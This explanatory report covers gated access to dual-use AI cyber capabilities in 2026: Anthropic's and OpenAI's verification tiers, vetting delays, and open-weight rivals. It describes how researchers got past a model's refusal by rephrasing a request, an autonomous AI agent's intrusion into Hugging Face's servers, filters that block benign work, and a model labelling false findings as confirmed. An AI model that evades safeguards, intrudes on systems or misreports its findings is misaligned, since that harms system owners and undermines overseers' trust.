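# Vetting capacity and gated access to dual-use AI capabilities

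## What gated access is and why it needs a vetting process

Gated access means giving a powerful AI capability only to users whom its developer or a government has checked and approved. It applies to dual-use capabilities, which can be used to protect or to harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or engineering viruses. In 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a program to verify applicants, mainly people who work in cybersecurity. Legitimate users who find these programs too slow can instead use tools that need no approval. Most of these tools are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and modify. The effectiveness of gated access therefore depends a good deal on how many applicants a program can vet, how quickly and how accurately.

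### The same request from an analyst and an attacker

A security analyst at a hospital learns that the billing software has a flaw, one of hundreds waiting for repair. To decide whether to fix it tonight or let it wait, the analyst asks an AI model to write a short program that triggers the flaw, to see whether an outsider could break in through it. An attacker targeting the hospital would ask for the same program in the same words. AI companies screen requests with classifiers, automated filters that work on the text of the exchange, and a filter that has only that text must block both people or let both through. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, lists the validation of exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of a flaw) as work that its models may block.

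Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, ran into a version of this in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent had broken into its servers, and staff wanted a model to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. To do this, they had to submit real attack commands and malicious code to commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and reported that OpenAI had admitted its own models carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted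 models.

A better filter would help only so far, because a request can't establish who owns the system, whether the owner agreed to the test, or what the person will do with the result. These facts separate the analyst from the attacker, and an attacker can lie about all three or rephrase the request. Katie Moussouris, who created the first programs at Microsoft and the Pentagon that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, described an example of rephrasing in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Researchers gave Anthropic's Fable 5 model some code with known or planted flaws and asked it to "review the code for security issues". The model declined. They then asked it to "fix this code", which worked, and with several manual steps they turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris thinks no one can remove this ability without making the model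 worse at repairing software. To repair a flaw, a model has to locate it, and a script that tests the repair is close to one that triggers the flaw.

OpenAI's February 2026 program announcement, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, makes the same point about the request "Find vulnerabilities in my code," which could come from someone about to patch the code or someone about to attack it.

Intent matters more for some requests than for others, though. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and aims to allow benign ones, such as debugging. Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly reachable systems, tends to favour defenders, and Anthropic allows many of these requests. High-risk dual use covers exploit development and penetration testing, which is breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak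 points. Anthropic writes that the difference between legitimate and harmful cases in this class is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" For Fable 5, the company blocks these requests until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

Biology has a similar middle band. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses 542 test questions to measure which biology requests models decline. It recommends that models withhold answers to 249 of them, on matters such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, from general users, with a possible exception for biosecurity specialists after deeper vetting. Another 144 are harmless, and models should always answer them. The remaining 149 concern methods with both real misuse potential and ordinary scientific value, such as general virus engineering, and the paper recommends answering them only for verified researchers.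 In both fields, this middle band gives a company reason to check who is asking.

### To everyone, to no one, or to approved users

A developer can release a dual-use capability to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it only to approved users. Companies can combine these options by selling a model to the public with its riskiest abilities blocked and lifting some of the blocks for approved customers. The approved group can be small or large. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave early access to a model with exceptional skill at finding software flaws, began with about 50 partners, while OpenAI has aimed to reach thousands of individuals. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's cybersecurity plan rejects both unrestricted release and limiting such capabilities to a few selected organizations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company's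 approach as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them.

The policy literature refers to limiting a capability to approved users as "differential access", which means shaping who gets it so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Proponents point to problems with the alternatives. Releasing the tool to everyone gives it to criminals on the same day as hospitals, and the criminals may well use it sooner, since a hospital has to test it, train its staff and fit it into old systems. Withholding it restrains only the people who would have relied on that one developer. A hostile state can steal the model or build its own, and less capable attackers can wait for open-weight models to catch up. Defenders would then first encounter the capability in an attack. Early access is meant to let selected defenders use that waiting period to prepare.

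Proponents of gated access would reserve it for capabilities that pose a concrete and serious threat, because gating costs money and shuts out people who would have done useful work. Where open-weight models already match a capability, they would rather promote it widely among defenders than gate it. They say recipients should have sound security, ways to oversee their own staff's use of the model, and no history of malicious behaviour. Priority should go to organizations whose work protects many others, such as the makers of operating systems. Access should become more restricted as capability rises, and at the extreme the developer would keep the model to itself, run it on defenders' behalf and share only the findings. Approval must also come with strong login controls and continued monitoring, because approved users become attractive targets for thieves.

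They concede that administering a gate can itself delay legitimate defenders, and that it favours large organizations with staff to fill in forms. Independent security researchers whose work would justify access may number in the tens of thousands. A company can choose 50 partners by telephone, but it needs a procedure to vet that many researchers.

### Speed and error

Two measures describe how fast such a procedure runs. Throughput is the number of applications a program decides per day. Latency is the time from application to usable access, including any setup after approval. They are linked through the backlog of applications awaiting a decision. If 300 people apply each day and the reviewers can decide 250 cases, the backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 1,500 after a month. The newest applicant then waits six days before anyone opens the file, even if the review takes ten minutes.

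Vetting can fail by approving someone who will misuse the capability or by rejecting a legitimate applicant. A rejection is the verification program's decision about a person, whereas a block is the model or its filter refusing a single request. Stricter evidence requirements usually reduce wrong approvals but increase wrong rejections. For example, requiring professional certificates keeps out some impostors but also some self-taught researchers with excellent records. The tradeoff depends on the base rate, which is the share of applicants who intend misuse. If that share is one in a thousand, almost everyone burdened by a stricter rule is honest.

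Verifying a person's identity is also weaker evidence of their intent than it might seem. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compared Anthropic's program to the "know your customer" checks that banks run. A bank identifies the customer, establishes what activity is normal for that customer, and examines risky accounts more closely. Identification shows only who someone is, so a program that stops there leaves out the harder task of inferring intent from conduct.

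### Two meanings of outcompeting

A verification program might "outcompete" the ungated alternatives by keeping legitimate users in a monitored channel. A company that hosts a model can log requests, notice a stolen account and withdraw access, and Anthropic requires participants in its program to accept data retention so that it can do this. The company loses these abilities when an analyst moves to an open-weight model on a private machine. Faster vetting removes one reason to leave, but the speed needed depends on the job. A two-day wait hardly matters for a penetration test planned for next month, but it would have been useless to a Hugging Face team that had not applied before the intrusion. The alternatives also have advantages besides speed. GLM-5.2 let Hugging Face keep the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside its own systems, which an outside provider could not have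 offered however quickly it approved access.

Outcompeting can also mean keeping the capability from attackers, but faster vetting does much less to achieve that. Attackers can use any tool that doesn't require approval, including open-weight models, however quickly Anthropic vets applicants. Vetting speed matters to this aim only until an ungated tool of equal strength exists, because until then approved defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have equal means of exploiting them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this interval as preparation time. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If the lag is four months, a two-week wait for approval uses up about a ninth of it.

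Uren (2026), writing in June, went further and argued that open-weight advances had made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos models moot. That is a serious objection to gating as a way of denying attackers a capability, but a much weaker one to gating as a way of keeping honest users where someone can spot misuse. The lag between closed and open-weight models may also grow. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

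### Is vetting the bottleneck?

The bottleneck claim is that vetting capacity, more than anything else, limits what defenders get out of gated access. The direct evidence for it is limited. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its offensive-testing tier within two weeks, and says that reviews are taking longer "because of high demand". OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls for automated and objective checks in place of "manual decisions". However, Anthropic reports no such delay for its basic defensive tier, and OpenAI's reasoning is partly a matter of principle, since the company thinks it inappropriate as well as impractical to decide centrally who may defend themselves.

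In three rival explanations, the constraint is something other than reviewing capacity. One way to compare them with the bottleneck claim is to ask what would change if a company doubled its reviewing staff overnight.

Faster vetting would not widen access if the constraint lies in the criteria or in political decisions. In spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to extend Mythos to about 70 more companies, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. In June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US rules treat giving a controlled technology to any noncitizen as an export (Fortune, 2026), so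 Anthropic cut off all its users to comply. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic has since restored Fable 5 worldwide, but while the order stood, the speed of its reviewers made no difference.

The queue may be a symptom of filters that block too much. If so, more reviewers would shorten the wait for people who should never have needed to apply. Anthropic says it blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", and that it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Helton was blocked in April after asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for a common developer tool. Hugging Face was trying to do log analysis and incident response, which Anthropic lists as benign uses, so that case is better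 evidence of an imprecise filter than of slow vetting. Narrower filters would reduce the number of applicants, but they are hard to build. Anthropic calls it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise enough when the same skill can help or destroy. Even a very precise filter could not settle the hospital analyst's request, because the harmless and harmful cases share the same text.

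The remaining alternative explanation is that people repair flaws more slowly than AI finds them. Doubling the number of reviewers would then add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that volunteers and companies had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers of open-source software. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures. The company said the count was low because most disclosures were recent and some repairs go unannounced, but it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Firms repairing their own code moved faster, making more than 2,100 patches in three weeks with another Anthropic model, so access may still be the limit for them.

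The backlog of flaws has so far done less harm than its size suggests. The security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*. That figure covers the first half of 2026, when the strongest models had been in use for only a few months, and evidence of exploitation often surfaces late. Vetting is still useful when patching is slow, because some of the work that requires gated access helps with patching. The hospital analyst, for example, wants to test the exploit to decide which repair comes first.

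## How the AI companies' verification programs work and how long they take

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two separate access programs. It chose the members of Project Glasswing and gave them its Claude Mythos models. The Cyber Verification Program took applications from security professionals and relaxed the filters on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company merged the two on October 6. Applicants now choose among three tiers, all of which include Mythos, and Glasswing's members move to the highest. Users don't need approval to review their own source code or repair known flaws, but Anthropic's public models block most other cybersecurity work, so many professionals have to apply.

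### Applying to Anthropic

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users per organization | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, with a warning of delays |
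| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Applicants start in an online portal. Anthropic approves an organization's account rather than a person, and it accepts only one application per organization, which an owner or administrator must submit. The hospital analyst who wants to test a flaw tonight would first have to find whoever administers the hospital's account. An approval on the analyst's personal account wouldn't carry over to the hospital's.

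Every applicant must prove their identity. Individuals show a physical passport, driver's license or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also provide their legal name, address and business registration number. Applicants then describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections against account theft.

That is nearly everything Defense Access requires. Applicants must also protect logins with a second proof of identity and replace API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys and will require login methods that resist phishing. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) described eligible researchers as having a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't list such a record among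 its submission requirements for individuals, although it may still count in the review.

Red Team Access requires much more paperwork. A company with its own red team, meaning staff who attack the company's systems to test its defences, must show that it has a working security program. It can do this with a recognized security certificate or a bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, that has run for at least 12 months. The company also names the team's lead and approximate headcount, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and submits evidence of skill, such as testers' certificates, published research or a redacted test report. An established testing firm can qualify with a single credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm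 without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Much of this evidence comes from bodies that have already done some vetting. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A reviewer can quickly confirm an entry in a public registry, but judging an unknown tester's skill and honesty takes more work. This puts capable people who aren't in a registry at a disadvantage. An independent penetration tester can't apply for Red Team Access, because Anthropic offers it only to organizations.

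Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test systems such as flight software or interbank transfer systems, and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

An applicant with complete papers can still be refused, for reasons that more reviewers would not change. Anthropic said in October that it might not grant access to an organization whose main business is outside defence, or one that operates where a government could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because others might repurpose the capability.

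### From submission to usable access

Applicants can't edit or withdraw an application after submitting it, but those Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. If the seven days run from the decision, a Defense applicant with weak evidence would need about eleven days to succeed on the second attempt: two for the rejection, seven of waiting and two for the new decision. While Red Team applicants wait, Anthropic grants them any lower tier they qualify for and continues the rest of the review.

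Approved customers do not always get access immediately. On enterprise accounts, an administrator must first assign it to particular users or workspaces, which are separate areas within the account. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 users, and an organization that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five business days after approval, so if the decision takes two days, they can start using it in about nine.

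Approval takes longer for testing firms that work for clients. Ordinary approval covers an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, along with bug-bounty research that members do independently. Client work needs an additional approval for each service or product, and a firm can apply only after Anthropic has admitted it to a tier. The target for this review is about a week, so if every review met its target, a penetration-testing firm would wait about three weeks before it could use Red Team Access for a paying client. The firm's own staff would have to run the model, and the client would receive only finished work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts to the model.

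Anthropic requires data retention for members, but an organization that already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the program without retention for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing an arrangement that would let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control. Most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers various developers' models, currently can't join because Bedrock does not support human review of automated warnings. An organization that wants to keep its data in-house, as Hugging Face did in July, might prefer an open-weight model even if Anthropic approved its application within an hour.

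### Targets and reported waits

Just after the October relaunch, Anthropic aimed to send every applicant a decision or a request for more information within seven business days, or nine to eleven calendar days. It later replaced this with separate targets, in rules that already cover Claude Mythos 5.2, a November release. The target for Defense applicants is now two days, while the target for Red Team Access has lengthened to two weeks, not counting delays that Anthropic attributes to high demand. Anthropic tells applicants whose reviews run late that they need not reapply or contact support.

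Users' accounts are anecdotal, and few give dates. One detailed account is *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026). Van de Meer writes a German-language technology blog and reports security problems to the owners of the affected systems. On September 26, Claude Code flagged a session as cybersecurity work and handed it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Van de Meer hadn't planned any offensive work and had met similar interruptions while tracing a software crash. Anthropic's filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

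Van de Meer applied the same day for access covering basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty work. The portal asked for photo identification, a description of the work and publicly verifiable evidence, and van de Meer offered the blog and some public profiles as evidence. The form took less than a day, and the application then went to Anthropic's safeguards team for review. Under the October rules, new individual applicants can get only Defense Access, so the relaunch opened Mythos to independent researchers but narrowed what they can ask for. Van de Meer endorsed the restriction on dual-use work and would have worried more without it.

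The longest waits on record came mostly from the lack of a way to apply. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Anthropic was working on a formal application process for its Mythos models but gave no date for it. In August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) to extend the verification program to Mythos, and did so on October 6. For most organizations, then, six months passed between the launch of Glasswing and the first chance to apply for direct access to the model, far longer than a review time of two days or two weeks. AISI put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, so this delay alone could have used up the whole head start.

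### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI relied more on automated checks from the start. It opened Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and invited teams that wanted more permissive models to express interest in a separate, invitation-only program. In April, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The company had begun with automated identity checks and was adding tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. Trusted Access is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

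Individuals apply for Blue through a web page that shows which requirements they still lack. OpenAI requires a paid plan and a setting called Advanced Account Security, which replaces ordinary logins with two stronger sign-in methods. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device whose login credential can't be copied. A credential on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet this requirement, and OpenAI does not accept certain key models. Existing users had until October 1, 2026, to comply. Applicants must meet these conditions before they can begin the identity check, so someone without a key has to buy one first.

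Organizations follow a separate route and may deal with OpenAI's staff instead of an automated check. Members of a small business workspace who hold individual access may be surprised that they must still enable Advanced Account Security, which is unavailable on accounts that a large company manages. Daybreak Red requires its own approval, and GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialized model, requires a further approval.

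If the identity check fails, the applicant may get another attempt. Support staff can't override the decision, grant access or explain which check the applicant failed. OpenAI also can't approve accounts in some regions, whatever the applicant's credentials. It rejects anyone the check identifies as under 18.

Approved users can also lose access if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key on the account. To regain it, they have to fix the problem, repeat the identity check and go through a review that may end in rejection. Someone who loses every sign-in method but still has a recovery key must wait 48 hours to finish recovering the account. The delay is a sensible defence against thieves, but it would be painful for someone responding to an intrusion.

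In one case, OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process, corrected it, and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologized and told these users by email to reapply under current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI has not said how many accounts lost access or for how long. Any legitimate defenders among them lost access because of OpenAI's error. Automated checks save reviewers' time, but they can repeat one mistake across many accounts before anyone notices.

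OpenAI sets no target time for its decisions. It tells applicants that the verification steps "may be quick" but that access depends on a broader review and on setup. After approval, changes to an organization's settings take effect in about 10 to 15 minutes. OpenAI's data rules are looser than Anthropic's, since joining Daybreak does not change a customer's retention settings. For GPT-6 Cyber, a project that keeps no data must set up special safety processing, and OpenAI accepts connections only from network addresses it has approved.

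### From 50 partners to open applications

Anthropic expanded Glasswing by invitation. It announced the program on April 7 with eleven named partners (including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organizations. On June 2, after several weeks of work with the US government and the security industry, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Axios put the total at more than 200 companies and governments.

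In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Adding 150 members in eight weeks is about 19 a week, and at that pace, admitting 100,000 applicants would take about a century. Anthropic chose these partners with care and never meant to admit applicants at that pace on a larger scale, but the gap between the pace and the expected need explains why it moved to open applications, standard evidence and a two-day target for the lowest tier.

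Anthropic has also reduced the number of people who need direct access. In August it let enterprise customers run Mythos 5 scans through Claude Security, a product that reports problems in a customer's code and suggests repairs. It also began working with security companies to build the model into their tools. The reasoning is that a malicious user can steer a model through open-ended prompts but can do much less with a product that returns only a patch or an alert. A hospital that mainly wants to repair its own code could therefore use Mythos without waiting for a reviewer, while an analyst who wants a working exploit would still have to apply.

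No total number of applicants has been published for either company's program. The closest figure for OpenAI is its April goal of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For Anthropic, *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* announces what it calls the first public map of how the industry uses the program. Such a map can at best give a minimum number of approvals, since some members will never announce that they joined, and rejected firms have little reason to announce their rejection.

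### Approved users still meet blocks

Both companies warn that approval removes only some of the blocks. Anthropic tells members to expect some refusals of work that their tier allows, sometimes for administrative reasons, such as a member working in the wrong workspace. It also bars everyone from certain activities, such as extortion and attacks that knock a service offline. OpenAI distinguishes between system-level filters, which can stop, slow or reroute a request, and the model's own refusals. Either can affect an approved user if a request looks offensive or too ambiguous.

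*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from an evaluation called CyScenarioBench. Without approval, the filters blocked every task on the first prompt. With Defense Access, they still blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. The results suggest that the filters distinguish between the two tiers, at least on these tasks. A Defense member who needs the offensive capability will therefore get little use out of a two-day approval, and the wait that matters for such work is the one for Red Team Access.

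OpenAI also sets different rules for different models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the more capable Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red approval. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers too.

Anthropic's biology safeguards remain in force in every tier of its cybersecurity program, so approval there doesn't help a scientist whose questions fall into the middle band that Marshall and colleagues would reserve for verified researchers. That scientist needs a different kind of check, because a testing certificate or a CVE credit is not evidence of the laboratory, training or institutional oversight that would justify an answer about virus engineering.

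### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing partly tests whether patching is a tighter constraint than vetting, because its members already had access to the strongest model. Anthropic reported that in the first month the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and that several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

The Hacker News reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. Anthropic rated more than 33,000 of the total as high or critical in severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Spread evenly over 200 members, 129,000 flaws would come to 645 each, and a company with that many verified flaws to repair has less use for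 a tool that finds more.

Repairs are harder to count because companies such as Microsoft or Cisco can patch their own software without announcing it, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic keeps a public tally for open-source code. As of November 2, its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% of those genuine. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, and maintainers had published repairs for 629 flaws.

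VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a lower figure of 217 repairs and noted that the tally grew by 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2. According to Cornelißen, the figures differ because VulnCheck counted flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the figure of 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repaired software. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the dispute, though Cornelißen confirmed its individual figures.

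Even by the larger count, repairs lag far behind reports. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, wrote that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97, or 6%. By November the share had doubled to 12%, but the number of reported, unrepaired flaws had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,450, because Anthropic had reported another 3,491 flaws and maintainers had repaired only 532 more. Some of those reports are recent, and a repair can take months.

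A second shortage is of people to validate flaws before they are patched. In May, The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported 1,726 validated flaws. By November the total was about 6,000, but outside firms had checked only 17% of all candidates. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, quoted the company's admission that it remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic responded in October with OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers request scans of their projects and sort the results themselves. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything, so some of the 5,087 reported flaws may be unchecked.

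Maintainers then have to check the reports, which can be poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still undecided. In May, he had spent hours on five findings that Mythos had labelled as confirmed, and only one proved to be a flaw, and it was minor. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only as public issues, because of an "avalanche" of them from all sources. Curl is only one project and has been examined unusually closely, so its rate of false alarms may be higher than most.

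Cornelißen's own project, KIberschutz, uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software. Its staff check every finding and attach reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. The project had reported all 120 of its findings, across 15 software projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. KIberschutz is a much smaller effort and has its own work to advertise, but its results suggest that the low repair rate partly reflects the quality of the reports.

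For volunteer-run open-source software, these figures support the view that checking and patching flaws is a tighter constraint than vetting applicants. Anthropic can already scan this code itself, so approving more applicants would help mainly where the new members are maintainers, who are eligible for Defense Access and could use it to check and repair reported flaws. Anthropic similarly wrote in June that the bottleneck had become "verifying, disclosing, and patching", and security experts told Todd much the same in October in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*. That month, Anthropic (2026) conceded in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

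Anthropic also repairs its own code quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported more than 18,000 repairs to Anthropic's internal systems, nearly 30 times the total for all the open-source projects. Few companies have Anthropic's engineers or its models, and an internal issue may be far easier to repair than a flaw in software that millions of others run. Still, the figure adds to the evidence that access, rather than patching, may be what limits paid security teams with authority over their own code.

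Flaw counts also leave out much of what approved users do, such as reconstructing an intrusion, analyzing malware or testing whether a hospital's firewall holds. Nobody files a CVE for these tasks, and patching isn't the next step, so a slow approval directly delays the work.

### What the companies do not publish

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many people have applied, how many it has approved, or how many it has rejected and why. Anthropic publishes target decision times but not actual waits or how often it meets the targets, and OpenAI publishes none of these. The number of reviewers and the number of approved accounts that either company later removed for misuse are also unknown.

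These gaps make it hard to identify the bottleneck, because each possible cause would affect the numbers differently. If there were too few reviewers, the backlog would grow, but most applicants would eventually be approved. If the filters blocked too much, many applicants would be people whose work, like van de Meer's crash report, should never have triggered one. If the criteria were strict, decisions would be quick and many applicants would be rejected. Anthropic's remark about high demand for Red Team Access is consistent with a shortage of reviewers, but without monthly counts of applications and decisions, outsiders can't tell whether 50 firms are waiting or 5,000.

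## How strong the ungated alternatives are and who has switched to them

A security professional waiting for Anthropic or OpenAI to decide on access can run an open-weight model in the meantime. How much the wait matters depends on how much worse that model is at the job. Government institutes and private testers measured the difference several times in 2026, mostly in cybersecurity. They usually expressed it as a capability lead, the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and most of their estimates fall between four and seven. Nobody has measured how many defenders have switched.

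### The tests of July 2026

AISI based its July estimate on two kinds of test. The first, narrow tasks, each test a single skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The 70 tasks ranged from 18 that a data analyst could attempt to eight that usually take an expert with at least ten years' experience, and AISI allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

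The cyber ranges are simulated networks with planted flaws. They test whether a model that starts with a foothold inside can carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them and because a stall can mean either that the model lacked a technique or that it lost track of a long plan.

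The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, which supports the four-month figure.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. At list prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Price gives a firm that runs thousands of such tasks a reason to prefer the open model, regardless of approval.

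AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. Results on the cyber ranges, however, overstate every model's ability, because no defender reacts to the attack and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The estimate covers only cybersecurity.

AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the best American models. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript to measure how far a model gets from reaching a flaw to taking control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported an average of 76.2%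 for the leading American models. The American models took full control on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading models. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models finish it in six or seven out of ten.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, saw the same pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 is the first open-weight model to solve any part of CyScenarioBench, which Anthropic also used to compare its access tiers. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open-weight or not, had done so. Kimi K3 made progress on a harder set of tasks that require original research on real targets, but solved none of them. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations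 than to a lack of knowledge.

The two institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the scores show the most an approved customer could get. Customers without approval get a model that blocks exploit development, whereas Kimi K3 attempted everything the testers asked and scored 32%. The lead in months therefore reflects the benefit of approval and overstates what the public version of a closed model offers a security professional.

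The Decoder suggested that gating may explain why Kimi K3 was strong at general tasks but weak at exploits. The US government's science adviser had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so outputs collected that way would contain few examples of them. The accusation is unproven, and open-weight developers soon found other ways to close the gap in exploit ability.

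### Z.ai restricts GLM-5.3 for two weeks

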